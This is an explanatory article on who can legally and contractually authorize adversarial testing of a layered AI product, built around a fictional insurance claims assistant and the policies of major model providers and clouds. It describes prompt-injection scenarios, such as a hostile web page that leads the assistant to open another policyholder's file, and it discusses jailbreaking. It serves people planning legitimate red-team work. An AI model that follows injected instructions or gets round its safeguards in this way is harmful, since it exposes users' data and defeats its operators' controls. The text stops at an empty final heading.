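# Who can authorize adversarial testing of a layered AI product

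## What is being tested, and what counts as permission?

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so that its makers can find and fix flaws before an attacker exploits them. In AI, it is usually called red teaming. Testers do many of the same things as attackers, and their work is legal largely because they have permission. In the United States, the United Kingdom and many other countries, accessing a computer system without permission can be a crime.

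When one company writes a program and runs it on its own machines, that company can give permission to test it. But in many AI products, one company builds the application, a second trained the model inside it, a third rents out the machines the model runs on, and others supply the search engine or the database. This is a layered AI product, and each part under one party's control is a layer. Whose permission does a tester need before attacking a layered product, and is any one company's permission enough?

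### The claims assistant

The running example is a fictional claims assistant. An insurer buys it from a software company so that policyholders can ask about their claims in a chat window. The software company is the application owner, which means it builds the product and holds the contracts with the other layers.

Suppose a policyholder asks the assistant about a storm-damage claim and also asks it to change the phone number on file. The message goes to the software company's server, which adds standing instructions and forwards everything to a reseller, a cloud platform through which customers reach other companies' models. The model runs on the reseller's machines. It first outputs a request for a web search on storm claims, which goes to a hosted tool, a function that the model can call and that runs on another party's servers. The search company's servers fetch some pages written by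 people with no connection to the insurer. The model then outputs a request to read the policyholder's record. That request goes through a plugin, a connector supplied by the vendor whose servers hold the insurer's customer records. A write request then changes the phone number, and the answer appears in the chat window. Handling the message has involved four companies' servers, not counting those of the websites.

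The contracts follow a different route from the request. The policyholder has a contract with the insurer, and the insurer has one with the software company. The software company has contracts with the reseller, the search company, the plugin vendor and the model provider. The model provider developed the model and sets the rules for its use, but the request never reached a machine that it runs. Real products work this way. For Amazon's model platform, Bedrock, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of its own models, and a customer who uses them accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. For Alibaba's Qwen models, the seller is AWS, and Qwen licenses apply. So a developer who switches models inside one cloud account may also switch contracting parties, perhaps without noticing.

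The company that runs the model's server also varies. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon deploys models in accounts that the models' developers cannot access. AWS's *Data retention* adds that when Amazon's staff review content for abuse, the model provider does not see it. The claims assistant follows this pattern. Microsoft describes a different arrangement for Anthropic's Claude models on its Azure cloud, in which the processing happens in Azure but Anthropic operates it. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, content that Anthropic's safety systems flag stays on Azure for Anthropic to review. Customers can also choose a version that runs on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that customers are billed through Azure while Anthropic remains the seller. Two testers attacking the same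 model through different clouds could therefore need permission from different companies, which they could not identify from their invoices.

### What testers attack

Penetration testing is the oldest of the relevant practices. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US standards agency NIST, defines it as testing in which assessors mimic real-world attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network. A tester of the claims assistant might try to enter the vendor's database through a badly configured server. Such tests can damage systems or knock them offline, and NIST warns that skilled testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. It therefore puts documented management approval in the planning phase, before testing starts.

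Model red teaming tests a model's outputs. The tester sends prompts and looks for replies the model should not give, such as abusive text or discriminatory advice about a claim. Much of this is now automated. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which an attack model supplies the inputs, the target model responds, and a judge model evaluates the responses. None of this requires breaking into anything. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts consider model red teaming closer to stress testing than to the red teaming of computer security.

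*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) notes that in security, a red team is a group *authorized* to imitate an adversary. In AI, the paper uses the term for outside testing of released systems by people who may or may not have explicit consent. A security professional can reasonably assume that a red team has written permission, but for an AI red team that assumption may be wrong. Some companies do require authorization. OpenAI's guide to its own testing service, *Red teaming*, tells customers to submit only assets they own or have express authorization to test.

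Testing the whole product means attacking the claims assistant as a policyholder or an outsider would meet it, with search and records connected, and watching what happens in every layer. Possible failures include a rude reply and a changed record, which is usually worse. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects how models interact with users and their surroundings. They want red teaming of the system as well. Their "system" extends from the first decision to use AI to the product's retirement, and much of the work consists of asking difficult questions in meetings, which requires no legal authorization. The question of permission arises in the narrower part, where someone attacks the running product.

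Prompt injection shows why the connections matter. It means placing instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model acts on them against the wishes of whoever runs the product. The text may come directly from a user or be inside material that a tool fetches. In the second case, the hostile text can enter through the search company's layer and cause damage in the records vendor's layer. A penetration test of the vendor's servers or red teaming of the model with no tools attached could miss this.

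### Five things people call permission

A tester who claims to have permission may mean any of five things:

- a contract that allows the test;
- authorization in the sense of computer-misuse law;
- a legal safe harbor, which is a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that meets stated conditions;
- a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts used for such research;
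- technical access, meaning a login, key or test environment that works.

Authorization is the hardest of these to define, and its definition varies by country. Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in the section headed *Miscellaneous and general*, defines access to a program or data as unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and has no consent from anyone who is. Consent must therefore cover the kind of access the tester will use and come from someone entitled to control it, so a signed contract with anyone else is not enough.

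The best-known example of a testing contract whose authority was disputed comes from Iowa, where the state court administration hired a security company, Coalfire, in 2019 to test computer systems and buildings at county courthouses. One night that September, two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, broke into the Dallas County Courthouse and set off an alarm. They showed the officers their papers, and their lawyer, Diaz (2026), writes in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that the officers told them they were free to go. Then the sheriff arrived and sent them to jail on burglary charges. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), he insisted that he controls the courthouse and that only he can authorize such work.

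A law firm investigating for the state courts found that the judicial branch appeared to have authority over security in the areas it oversees inside county courthouses (Associated Press, 2019). It was unclear whether that authority extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The contract was also ambiguous about whether the testers could enter after hours. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and in January 2026 the two men settled their lawsuit for $600,000, but the settlement did not establish who could have authorized the test. Diaz, who is not neutral, calls the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the judicial branch, and the investigators' findings support him on this point. Burglary law differs from computer-misuse law, but a tester with a letter from the software company and none from the records vendor would be in a similar position.

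A promise not to sue can also come without authorization. Longpre and colleagues note that a company's legal safe harbor protects researchers from civil liability but does not change their criminal liability. The company's promise does not bind prosecutors. Even the US Justice Department's policy for testing its own systems, which the US Marshals Service publishes, does not limit federal prosecutors' authority to bring cases. A company can narrow this gap by promising not to sue and also stating that it consents to the research, and a careful tester looks for both statements.

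Neither statement prevents a company from suspending a researcher's account, which can stop the research without a lawsuit. Longpre and colleagues propose the technical safe harbor as a separate commitment for this reason. They describe an artist who was investigating whether the image generator Midjourney reproduced other people's work, and whose account the company suspended repeatedly, without warning or justification. They also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public-interest research. Longpre and colleagues were researchers with an interest in the proposal, and they withheld most of the details to protect colleagues, so their report is evidence that suspensions happened but gives little indication of how often.

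A tester can also have technical access without any promise about accounts. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. A researcher can then attack the model on a private machine, where no one can close an account. Longpre and colleagues give this as a reason Meta's Llama models are popular among testers. Such access is little help in testing the claims assistant, because its search tool and customer records do not come with the download.

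The other pairings come apart in more ordinary ways. The cases below all concern the fictional assistant.

| The tester has | The tester lacks | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A contract | A promise not to sue | The software company agrees to the test but keeps its right to claim damages if the assistant goes offline. |
| A contract | A promise about accounts | The model provider agrees to a set of hostile prompts but keeps its standing right to suspend any account it considers a risk. |
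| A contract | Technical access | The agreement covers the plugin, but the vendor never issues a login for a test customer. |
| Authorization | A promise not to sue | The plugin vendor consents to the access but reserves a claim for breach of confidentiality if the tester publishes. |
| Authorization | A promise about accounts | The reseller consents to a week of testing, and on the second day its abuse filter locks the account. |
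| Technical access | Authorization | A login meant for one test customer also opens other customers' records, which nobody agreed to. |
| A promise not to sue | Technical access | The search company welcomes good-faith research but sells its tool only to businesses, so an independent researcher cannot reach it. |

Testers have reason to worry about having their account locked. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may automatically check for breaches of its own terms and the model providers' terms, so a test that follows one company's rules can still be flagged for breaking another's.

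### Consent stops where control stops

A party can consent only for what it controls. The US Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017) applies this to an organization that keeps its data on a cloud storage company's servers, possibly next to other customers' data. Without an agreement with that company, the organization "may lack the authority" to let outsiders into those servers. The department adds that the service contract may already settle the matter. It labels the document as assistance with no legal force, but the warning still comes from the prosecutors' own office.

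The same limit appears in newer documents about AI. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programs through which outside researchers report flaws, launched a standard safe harbor for AI research that applies only to AI systems the adopting organization owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026). In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, adopting organizations acknowledge that they cannot authorize research on third-party AI systems and that the statement does not bind third parties. If the software company adopted this statement, it would cover testing of the company's own server, but testing the model, the search tool and the records would require someone else's permission.

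Ordinary software has outside suppliers too, but testing it usually involves them much less. The tester of a conventional website can often stay on the company's own machines. The US Department of Justice suggests defining a program's scope by such things as domain names, which a tester can check before sending anything. With the claims assistant, nearly every message typed into the chat window goes on to the reseller's machines so that the model can answer it. The tester also cannot be sure in advance which layers a message will reach, because the model's output determines whether a search runs or a record changes, and the test is meant to make that output go wrong. A tester could replace the search tool and the records with harmless copies, but would then no longer be testing the product that policyholders use.

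A fair objection is that the reseller and the model provider have already agreed to receive whatever policyholders type, including hostile prompts, so the tester may be breaking a provider's usage policy without gaining unauthorized access to anything. How far this argument goes depends on national law, and in Britain on whether a court would treat the hostile prompt as access of a different "kind". The argument looks strongest for the model, which exists to take in text from strangers. It looks much weaker for the customer records, because the vendor agreed to let the assistant look up a policyholder's own file, and a successful attack might open somebody else's.

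## What do model providers and resellers allow?

The model provider has agreed to process whatever policyholders type into the claims assistant, but only under its usage policy, the acceptable-use rules attached to its contract. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all have rules that apply to attacks on their models, but these rules conflict. Microsoft encourages its customers to attempt the sort of attack that Google forbids. Resellers add their own rules.

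Whether a test is allowed depends largely on whose safeguards the tester is trying to bypass. The software company has given the assistant instructions, such as to discuss only insurance and never to show one policyholder another's file, and it can hardly object if its own tester tries to get around them. A tester who gets the assistant to write a limerick has bypassed only those instructions. The provider has trained the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with making a weapon, and may run filters that block dangerous replies. A tester who gets the assistant to explain how to make nerve gas has bypassed the provider's safeguards. Getting it to open another policyholder's file may bypass both, if the provider has also trained the model to resist that kind of manipulation.

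### Anthropic's rule on jailbreaking

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including customers who reach its Claude models through a cloud provider and end users of products that integrate Claude. If the claims assistant runs on Claude, the usage policy is meant to cover the policyholder too, who may never have heard of Anthropic. It probably doesn't bind someone who never agreed to it, but Anthropic can enforce it against the software company, which did agree.

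The policy is undated, but its ban on "needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models took effect on November 12, 2026. A tester who types abuse to see how the assistant responds would presumably argue that the abuse was not needless.

The more important rule for testers, under the heading on platform abuse, forbids users to intentionally bypass the restrictions or guardrails in Anthropic's products. Its examples are jailbreaking (prompting a model into producing what its developer trained it to refuse) and prompt injection. The ban applies to anyone who acts "without prior authorization from Anthropic", so a letter from the software company, the insurer or the reseller does not meet the condition. The policy does not explain how to apply for the authorization.

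The ban probably doesn't cover the limerick prompt, because that prompt defeats a restriction the software company wrote, while the clause concerns restrictions within Anthropic's products and describes jailbreaking as a way to get harmful outputs. The nerve gas prompt is plainly banned. It is less clear whether the ban covers the request for the neighbor's file, but a careful tester would ask Anthropic first, since disclosing the file would be harmful and the tester would probably use prompt injection.

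The same policy permits security research on systems that the researcher owns or has the owner's authorization to test, but Anthropic limits this permission to the section on breaking into computers and networks. It lets a tester use Claude to look for holes in the software company's server. It does not lift the separate ban on jailbreaking Claude, even though the company owns the claims assistant. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has a similar limit. Approved users get adjusted safeguards for security work, so Claude refuses them less often, but the policy does not present approval as permission to attack the model.

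Some tests don't require an account. For example, a tester could put hostile text on a web page and wait for the assistant's search tool to fetch it. It is unclear whether that counts as submitting an input to Anthropic's product. The software company might still be responsible for the result, because Anthropic holds customers responsible for what their AI agents do through tools and connected systems. Anthropic also forbids actions that get around other platforms' terms, so a test that used Claude to break the search company's terms could breach Anthropic's policy too.

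Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user on suspicion of a violation alone. A blocked reply does not by itself indicate a violation. Anthropic also prohibits a tester who loses an account from continuing with another.

### Is a customer's own test "unsolicited"?

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective November 20, forbid customers to use its services for "unsolicited safety testing" or "circumventing our safeguards". The policy does not define either phrase. Both also appear in the October 2025 version, a copy of which the data company Databricks hosts with its documentation.

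Its advice to developers seems to point the other way. In OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, the company recommends red-teaming one's own application with inputs typical of someone trying to "break" it. It suggests checking whether the application wanders off topic, and whether a user can redirect it through prompt injection. A software company that follows this advice is certainly doing safety testing. Whether the testing is unsolicited depends on who has to do the soliciting:

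- OpenAI must have asked for the particular test. Almost every customer's test would then be unsolicited, including the ones OpenAI recommends.
- OpenAI must have asked for tests of that kind. The developer guidance would then count as a standing request to developers, though not to strangers.
- The owner of the tested product must have asked. The rule would then be aimed at people who use OpenAI's services to probe other people's products, and a software company that orders a test of its own has plainly asked for it.

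The reading that requires a specific request from OpenAI fits the texts worst. Under that reading, following OpenAI's own advice would break its policy, and OpenAI also sells red teaming to its customers. The texts do not settle which of the other two readings is right, but both allow the software company to test its own product. Under all three, an independent researcher who tests the claims assistant without asking anyone is doing unsolicited testing.

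The ban on circumventing safeguards is a bigger obstacle, because it has no qualifying word like "unsolicited". The limerick prompt still looks safe, since it doesn't circumvent any of OpenAI's safeguards. The nerve gas prompt looks forbidden, even if the software company ordered it. OpenAI's guidance recommends attempting a prompt injection, as in the neighbor's file test, which is good evidence that OpenAI does not mean to forbid the attempt. But guidance is weaker than a contract, and OpenAI requires customers to follow the policy. A software company planning a long campaign of such tests would be wise to get OpenAI's permission in writing.

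OpenAI grants exceptions to its policy case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. If OpenAI approved the software company's plan, the company could not assume that the approval also covered an outside firm it hired later or a new set of attacks.

The policy also allows customers to use the models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in a passage about training rival models and applies within the limits set there. It mainly clarifies that evaluating a model does not count as forbidden training, so it gives little support to someone who wants to defeat a safeguard. The training rules still apply to the test's outputs, which a company may not use to train a substitute for OpenAI's models.

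OpenAI's managed red-teaming service, which enterprise customers can use to test AI applications and agents, has tighter limits than OpenAI's general advice. Customers must own what they submit or have authorization to test it, and they may not analyze or report vulnerabilities in open-source or third-party code without OpenAI's express written permission. The software company could submit code it wrote for the claims assistant, but to submit the plugin vendor's connector it would need both the vendor's authorization and OpenAI's written permission. Most modern software contains some open-source code, so customers may find this rule hard to follow.

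OpenAI also points developers to Promptfoo, an open-source framework that generates adversarial test cases and helps developers inspect the responses. Using Promptfoo does not give anyone permission to attack a particular model. If the target is a hosted model, the prompts go to the provider's service, where the usage policy applies.

In its developer guidance, OpenAI recommends that applications send a "safety identifier", a scrambled label for each end user, with their requests. It says this reduces the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt access for the whole organization. If the software company gave its tester a separate identifier, OpenAI could trace the hostile prompts to the test rather than to policyholders. That would lower the risk of OpenAI suspending the whole account, though OpenAI does not promise to spare it.

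### What resale adds

If the claims assistant uses Claude through Bedrock, the software company has to satisfy both Anthropic and AWS, whose rules differ.

In its Responsible AI Policy, last updated on January 13, 2025, AWS (2025) forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters" or to prompt models into violating AWS's policies. Customers may not let others do so either, so they can't hire a red team to do it. Anthropic's ban mentions prior authorization, but AWS's policy has no exception for authorized testing. AWS could presumably agree to one by separate contract. In its service terms of May 2026, AWS (2026) requires customers to follow the policy when they use third-party models, so it applies to Claude as well as to Amazon's own models.

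The same policy requires customers who use AWS's AI services for consequential decisions, such as those affecting a person's health or access to critical benefits, to evaluate the risks and put appropriate testing in place. The policy doesn't strictly contradict itself, because many useful tests don't involve circumventing anything. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* advises customers to try a model on their own data and measure how often it refuses, on which subjects, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. The software company could learn a good deal this way about how the assistant treats honest policyholders, but much less about how it holds up against a determined attacker, because the tester would have to attempt what AWS forbids to find that out.

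AWS's service terms also allow "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of its services. This gives a red team only a weak argument that its work is allowed as an evaluation, because the permission does not mention safety filters and the same terms require compliance with the policy that protects them. The tester must also disclose to AWS everything needed to replicate the benchmark, presumably including the attack prompts, which many red teams would dislike.

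Anthropic's commercial terms apply as well. AWS's service terms of October 1, 2026 still bind customers to the terms of each third-party model they use, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms. The version of Anthropic's terms posted by AWS in June 2026 was dated August 18, 2025. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, so a software company planning a long test should check them again before it starts.

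These terms incorporate Anthropic's usage policy, so the ban on jailbreaking without authorization also applies to Claude on Bedrock. Several other clauses affect what the software company could lose from a test.

Anthropic may suspend a customer's access to some or all of its services if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking them, or that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice, but it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. One tester's prompts could therefore lead Anthropic to cut off the assistant for every policyholder, and the software company would have no claim against Anthropic.

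The indemnity clause could be more expensive. An indemnity is a promise to cover the cost of legal claims against someone else. Suppose a test on the live product exposes a real policyholder's medical details, and the policyholder sues Anthropic. The software company would have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment if the claim related to inputs from the company or its users, or to use that broke the usage policy. The contract's usual limit on damages, the fees paid over the previous 12 months, does not apply. Anthropic loses this protection to the extent that the claim arises from its own breach of the agreement or violation of law. With prior authorization, the test would not break the usage policy, but as the clause is worded, the software company would still owe the indemnity for claims about inputs. It should negotiate that point before testing with real records, or test with invented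 ones.

The terms also exclude "Third Party Features", features or content that other companies make available through Anthropic's services. Anthropic takes no responsibility for them, so its authorization to attack Claude would be a poor basis for attacking another company's tool reachable through Claude. It would be an even weaker basis for attacking the claims assistant's search tool and plugin, because the software company buys them under separate contracts.

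The software company needs AWS to waive its ban and Anthropic to give the authorization it requires, because permission from one does not count as permission from the other. In its guidance for customers whose requests are refused, AWS does not offer to obtain both permissions. It advises customers to check each provider's policy and explains that some restrictions are absolute, while providers may grant exceptions to others.

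OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many companies' models, comes closer to handling permission on the tester's behalf. Its *Red Teaming*, as posted in March 2026, forbids prompt injection, jailbreaking and similar tests without prior approval, because most model and provider terms do not support red teaming. Applicants must describe their research, the models and providers they will test, their techniques and their timeline. Approval is at OpenRouter's discretion and usually takes five business days. Testers who skip this step risk losing access to a model, a provider or their whole account. Choosing a no-data-retention option does not hide a test, because some safety filters examine prompts in transit.

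OpenRouter says that approval lets it coordinate with providers and keep the account from being flagged, but approval does not establish that every provider has consented. A tester whose plan includes Claude should ask whether Anthropic has authorized the test and keep the answer. Since November 20, OpenAI has required platforms that give third parties direct access to its models to obtain its approval, though an application that merely uses a model to power its features needs none. Someone who tests an OpenAI model through a platform without the required approval is relying on a company that lacks permission to offer the model.

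Application owners can pass all these terms on to their customers. *Additional AI Terms* (2026), from the software company Hyland, makes models provided through Bedrock subject to both AWS's service terms and the applicable third-party model terms. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) is a one-page list of links to policies from Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and AWS. If the owner of the claims assistant did the same, the insurer would have accepted a ban on jailbreaking when it bought the assistant, and its security team might not know about it.

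### Google and Microsoft

Google has the broadest ban. Its cloud platform's acceptable use policy, as posted in June 2026, forbids customers to test its services "in order to find limitations or vulnerabilities", or to evade filtering, except as their agreement expressly permits. Customers also may not allow anyone else to do so. This text replaced a version dated October 13, 2025 (Google, 2025).

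Taken literally, the policy would forbid a customer to check whether Google's Gemini model can read a blurry claim form, since that tests for a limitation. Google almost certainly doesn't intend this. It recorded in its log of contract changes that it clarified customers' "benchmark testing rights" in December 2025, so the agreement permits some testing. The policy applies more clearly to adversarial testing, because the purpose of such testing is to find vulnerabilities. The software company would need to find a clause in its own agreement that expressly allows it.

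Google's second policy, the *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), covers generative AI in the products that refer to it. It bars content that helps people get around safety filters, for example by manipulating a model into breaking Google's policies. Google may make exceptions for scientific or educational reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, but the policy sets out no way to apply for one. Google's general terms of service, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection "except as part of our safety and bug testing programs".

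A provider is also likely to notice an unannounced test. Google's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes automated classifiers and prompt logging for detecting violations by cloud customers. A Google help page about the prohibited use policy lists prompt injection among the signs of misuse. Prompts alone give a classifier little basis for distinguishing a paid tester from an attacker.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for enterprise AI services requires customers to test their applications thoroughly and continuously. Customers may generate content that the code otherwise forbids if they do so to evaluate safety systems and applications for their own use, or to test Microsoft's generative AI services within its testing rules. They may use the harmful results only for internal evaluation and reporting, so a researcher who published the worst replies from a permitted test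 could breach the code.

In those testing rules, Microsoft explicitly encourages attempts "to break out of AI system boundaries", including by getting past the restrictions in a system prompt (the standing instructions an application sends to a model). Testers must work in their own tenant, which is their customer environment in Microsoft's cloud, or on assets they have explicit authorization to test. They must not extract model weights, training data or other customers' documents, and once they have demonstrated a flaw they must stop and report it. Microsoft may interrupt an attack even if the test is valid, and the terms under which the customer bought the service still apply.

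Microsoft's testing rules cover only products and services that Microsoft owns or manages. Anthropic operates the Claude models on Azure, and its usage policy applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider. The software company could therefore run the tests that Microsoft encourages and still lack the authorization that Anthropic requires.

The table shows how each company's terms would apply to a test that the application owner has ordered on its own product. Several entries depend on interpretations of those terms that the companies have not confirmed.

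| Whose terms | Getting past the application owner's instructions | Getting past the provider's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably allowed if the output is harmless | Needs Anthropic's prior authorization |
| OpenAI | Recommended in OpenAI's developer guidance | Needs an exception for that partner and use |
| AWS | Allowed unless the model would break AWS's policies | Forbidden, with no exception in the policy |
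| OpenRouter | Needs approval if the tester uses prompt injection | Needs approval |
| Google, for cloud customers | Forbidden if it counts as testing Google's service for limitations | Forbidden unless the agreement expressly permits it |
| Microsoft | Encouraged in the customer's own tenant | Allowed for evaluation, within the testing rules |

### When the application owner runs the model

The software company could avoid most of these rules by running an open-weight model (one with published weights) on its own machines. The prompts would then not go to a provider or reseller, and the company could authorize tests of its own server.

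A license can still restrict what people do with the weights. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* covers a set of models that Google releases for health applications, and models that others derive from them. Google forbids attempts to override the models' safety filters or to intentionally make the models violate the policy. A hospital that attacked its own copy on its own computer could therefore breach its agreement with Google. Google would have difficulty noticing unless the hospital published the results, but the hospital's lawyers might object before a test began.

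Licenses can differ within one family of models. AWS links separately to the terms of each of the six Qwen models it sells on Bedrock, so the software company has to read the terms for the model it uses.

Open weights help only if the software company runs the model itself. When AWS runs a Qwen model on Bedrock, its Responsible AI Policy applies, including the ban on circumventing safety filters. A tester could download the same weights and, if the license allowed it, attack the model on their own hardware without asking AWS. If the software company installs the weights on rented cloud servers, it no longer uses the cloud provider's model service, but the provider's general rules on security testing still apply.

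Self-hosting also changes the product. AWS attributes refusals on Bedrock to the model's training, the provider's policies and the platform's own protections against abuse. A model on the software company's machines keeps its training but loses the platform's protections, so the software company has to supply and test its own filters. If the claims assistant that policyholders use runs on Claude, attacking a version that runs on a downloaded model will reveal flaws in the software company's instructions and server, but it won't show much about how Claude would respond. The search company and the plugin vendor still have their own terms.

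## What can the application owner, tool hosts and plugin vendors allow?

The software company behind the claims assistant can authorize attacks on anything it alone controls. It wrote the code on its server, the standing instructions that go to the model, and the configuration that determines which tools the model can call and whose records a request can reach. If the assistant opens a neighbor's file, the company may have given it a login that can read every file and relied on the model to request only the right one. A tester could find that mistake by reading the configuration, without needing permission from anyone outside the company.

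The company can also invent policyholders, fill their files with made-up claims and let a tester log in as one of them. If the tester then gets the assistant to open another invented policyholder's file, the test reveals a serious flaw without exposing a real customer's data. Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourages testers to create a few accounts for this purpose, and forbids them to use those accounts to reach data that is not their own.

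Using invented data does not remove the need for other permissions, because although the software company controls what is in the files, they still sit on servers that the plugin vendor controls.

| What the tester does | Can the software company permit it? | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the server code and settings | Yes | Nobody, unless some of the code belongs to a supplier |
| Gets the assistant to ignore the company's instructions | Yes | The model provider and the reseller, under their own rules |
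| Gets the assistant to open one invented policyholder's file for another | Yes, as far as the data goes | The plugin vendor, if its terms restrict testing |
| Sends the vendor's server malformed requests to see whether it crashes | No | The vendor, and any cloud company it rents from |
| Looks for other insurers' records on the same server | No | The vendor, and arguably the other insurers |
| Tries to open real policyholders' files | No | The insurer, within the limits of privacy law |

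The insurer can't simply approve the test in the last row. It may have no right to show its policyholders' records to a hired tester, even if it holds them lawfully. A policyholder could volunteer her own file, but a tester who is trying to make the assistant open the wrong file can't promise that it will open hers and not someone else's.

To test the assistant through the search tool, the software company could put a hostile page on a website it owns, and no other website owner would have cause to complain. But if the page entered the search company's public index, the search company's other customers could receive it, and their assistants might follow its instructions. The software company can't consent on their behalf. A tester who uses Claude to write the page may also break Anthropic's ban on seeding AI systems' sources with content that misrepresents its origin. Serving the page from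 a private copy of the search tool avoids the risk to other customers but makes the test less realistic.

### What a testing agreement contains

A company that hires outside testers normally signs a contract with them first. The scope clause names the systems the testers may attack, often by internet address, and another clause lists those that are off limits. The contract also sets the dates and permitted methods, and names someone to call if a system goes down.

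Staff on a UK government hosting platform kept a record of each test, which included the start date, the addresses the traffic would come from, the peak traffic and the testers' phone number, according to their manual page *Tenant Application Penetration and Load Testing*. They no longer had to notify AWS, whose cloud the platform ran on, but they still wanted to know that a test was under way and whom to contact if it caused trouble.

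The scope clause for the claims assistant is hard to write because every hostile message goes to a single address, owned by the software company, but its effects may appear elsewhere. A tester could stay within a scope that lists only that address and still alter a record on the vendor's server.

Two further clauses address who has the right to authorize the test. In a warranty of authority, the customer promises the tester that it has this right. The contract may also include an indemnity that protects the tester against claims by third parties.

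Suppose the software company warrants that it can authorize tests of the assistant and every connected system, but it never asked the plugin vendor for permission. The tester then accidentally takes the vendor's database offline for an afternoon. Because the warranty was false, the tester can normally recover its losses from the software company, subject to any cap in the contract. But the vendor never signed that contract, so it can still sue the tester, complain to the police or close the software company's account.

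The indemnity only determines who ultimately pays. It is worth no more than the software company can afford, and a court may refuse to enforce it for a criminal fine. It also cannot undo an arrest like the ones in the Iowa courthouse case. National law determines whether a tester who honestly believed a false warranty has a defense.

The tester therefore has good reason to ask for the vendor's own written consent, whatever the software company warrants. Microsoft requires outside testers on its Azure cloud to have explicit written authorization from the customer who owns the resources, and tells them to document it in the service agreement before testing begins. Microsoft does not grant that authorization on the customer's behalf. The authorization is also useful outside a lawsuit, because if Microsoft's automated systems flag a legitimate test as abuse, the tester can respond with it and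 a description of the work.

### How cloud companies divide the authority

Cloud companies had to deal with shared authority long before businesses connected chatbots to customer databases. A cloud customer controls the programs it installs, but the cloud company controls the machines they run on, which may also serve many other customers. At first, customers had to ask the cloud company before testing. Microsoft dropped that requirement for Azure on June 15, 2017, and by 2019 AWS had dropped it for eight of its services.

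AWS's list has since grown. AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting* now allows customers to test their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval for listed services. Cobalt's *What Is AWS Penetration Testing* (November 2025) gives a longer list, which includes rented virtual servers, several kinds of database and Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand. Cobalt's list does not include Bedrock, the model platform that the claims assistant uses. Cobalt sells penetration tests and does not speak for AWS, so a tester should check AWS's own list before starting.

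Even for services on the list, AWS forbids customers to conduct security assessments of "AWS services themselves", or of AWS infrastructure outside their own accounts. A software company that rents a database from AWS may therefore check whether its own database has a weak password, but may not attack the system Amazon uses to run all its customers' databases.

AWS says that any permission a customer gives to someone else likewise "cannot exceed the bounds of the specific customers' accounts and resources". The software company can let a hired tester into its own account, but it cannot authorize testing of another customer's account.

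AWS makes an exception to its bar on testing its own services for outside researchers, whom it invites to report flaws through a program on HackerOne. It treats good-faith research under the program's conditions as authorized. Researchers must stop if they encounter any user data and must report a suspected flaw within 72 hours. A hired tester could presumably take part, but would be relying on AWS's permission and following AWS's conditions, whatever the software company wanted. AWS also says it can't authorize research on third-party infrastructure, so the program doesn't cover the plugin vendor's own machines.

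AWS also asks customers to submit a request before a "red team" exercise, although an ordinary penetration test needs no approval. Its penetration testing policy describes such exercises as simulated attacks that test an organization's security awareness and response times. Testing an application with hostile prompts doesn't seem to fit that description, so a software company probably needn't submit a request just because it calls that testing red teaming.

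### A service that customers may not test

Some cloud services do not allow customers to run security tests on them at all. One example is Amazon Connect, a call center service that AWS now calls Connect Customer. AWS states in its *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* that it does not support any customer security or penetration tests of the service, because such tests carry an inherent risk of damage. AWS tests the service itself and refers customers with security requirements to their account team.

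Suppose the insurer runs a phone line on Connect so that policyholders can call the claims assistant. Neither the insurer nor the software company could then authorize a penetration test of Connect. It is less clear whether a tester would be allowed to phone the assistant and try to get it to ignore its instructions. That attack would target the software company's part of the product, but AWS's wording covers any customer security test and makes no exception for tests that don't target Connect itself.

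AWS permits load tests, in which a customer sends heavy traffic to see whether the system copes. The customer must have AWS's written approval at least two weeks before the test, run it between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. local time, and name an emergency contact. AWS may suspend an account that runs a load test without approval, and warns that unauthorized testing might lead to criminal prosecution. Even with approval, the customer remains responsible for any damage to AWS, other customers or outsiders, so permission from the party that controls a system does not necessarily protect the tester from paying for an accident.

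### How Microsoft and Google differ

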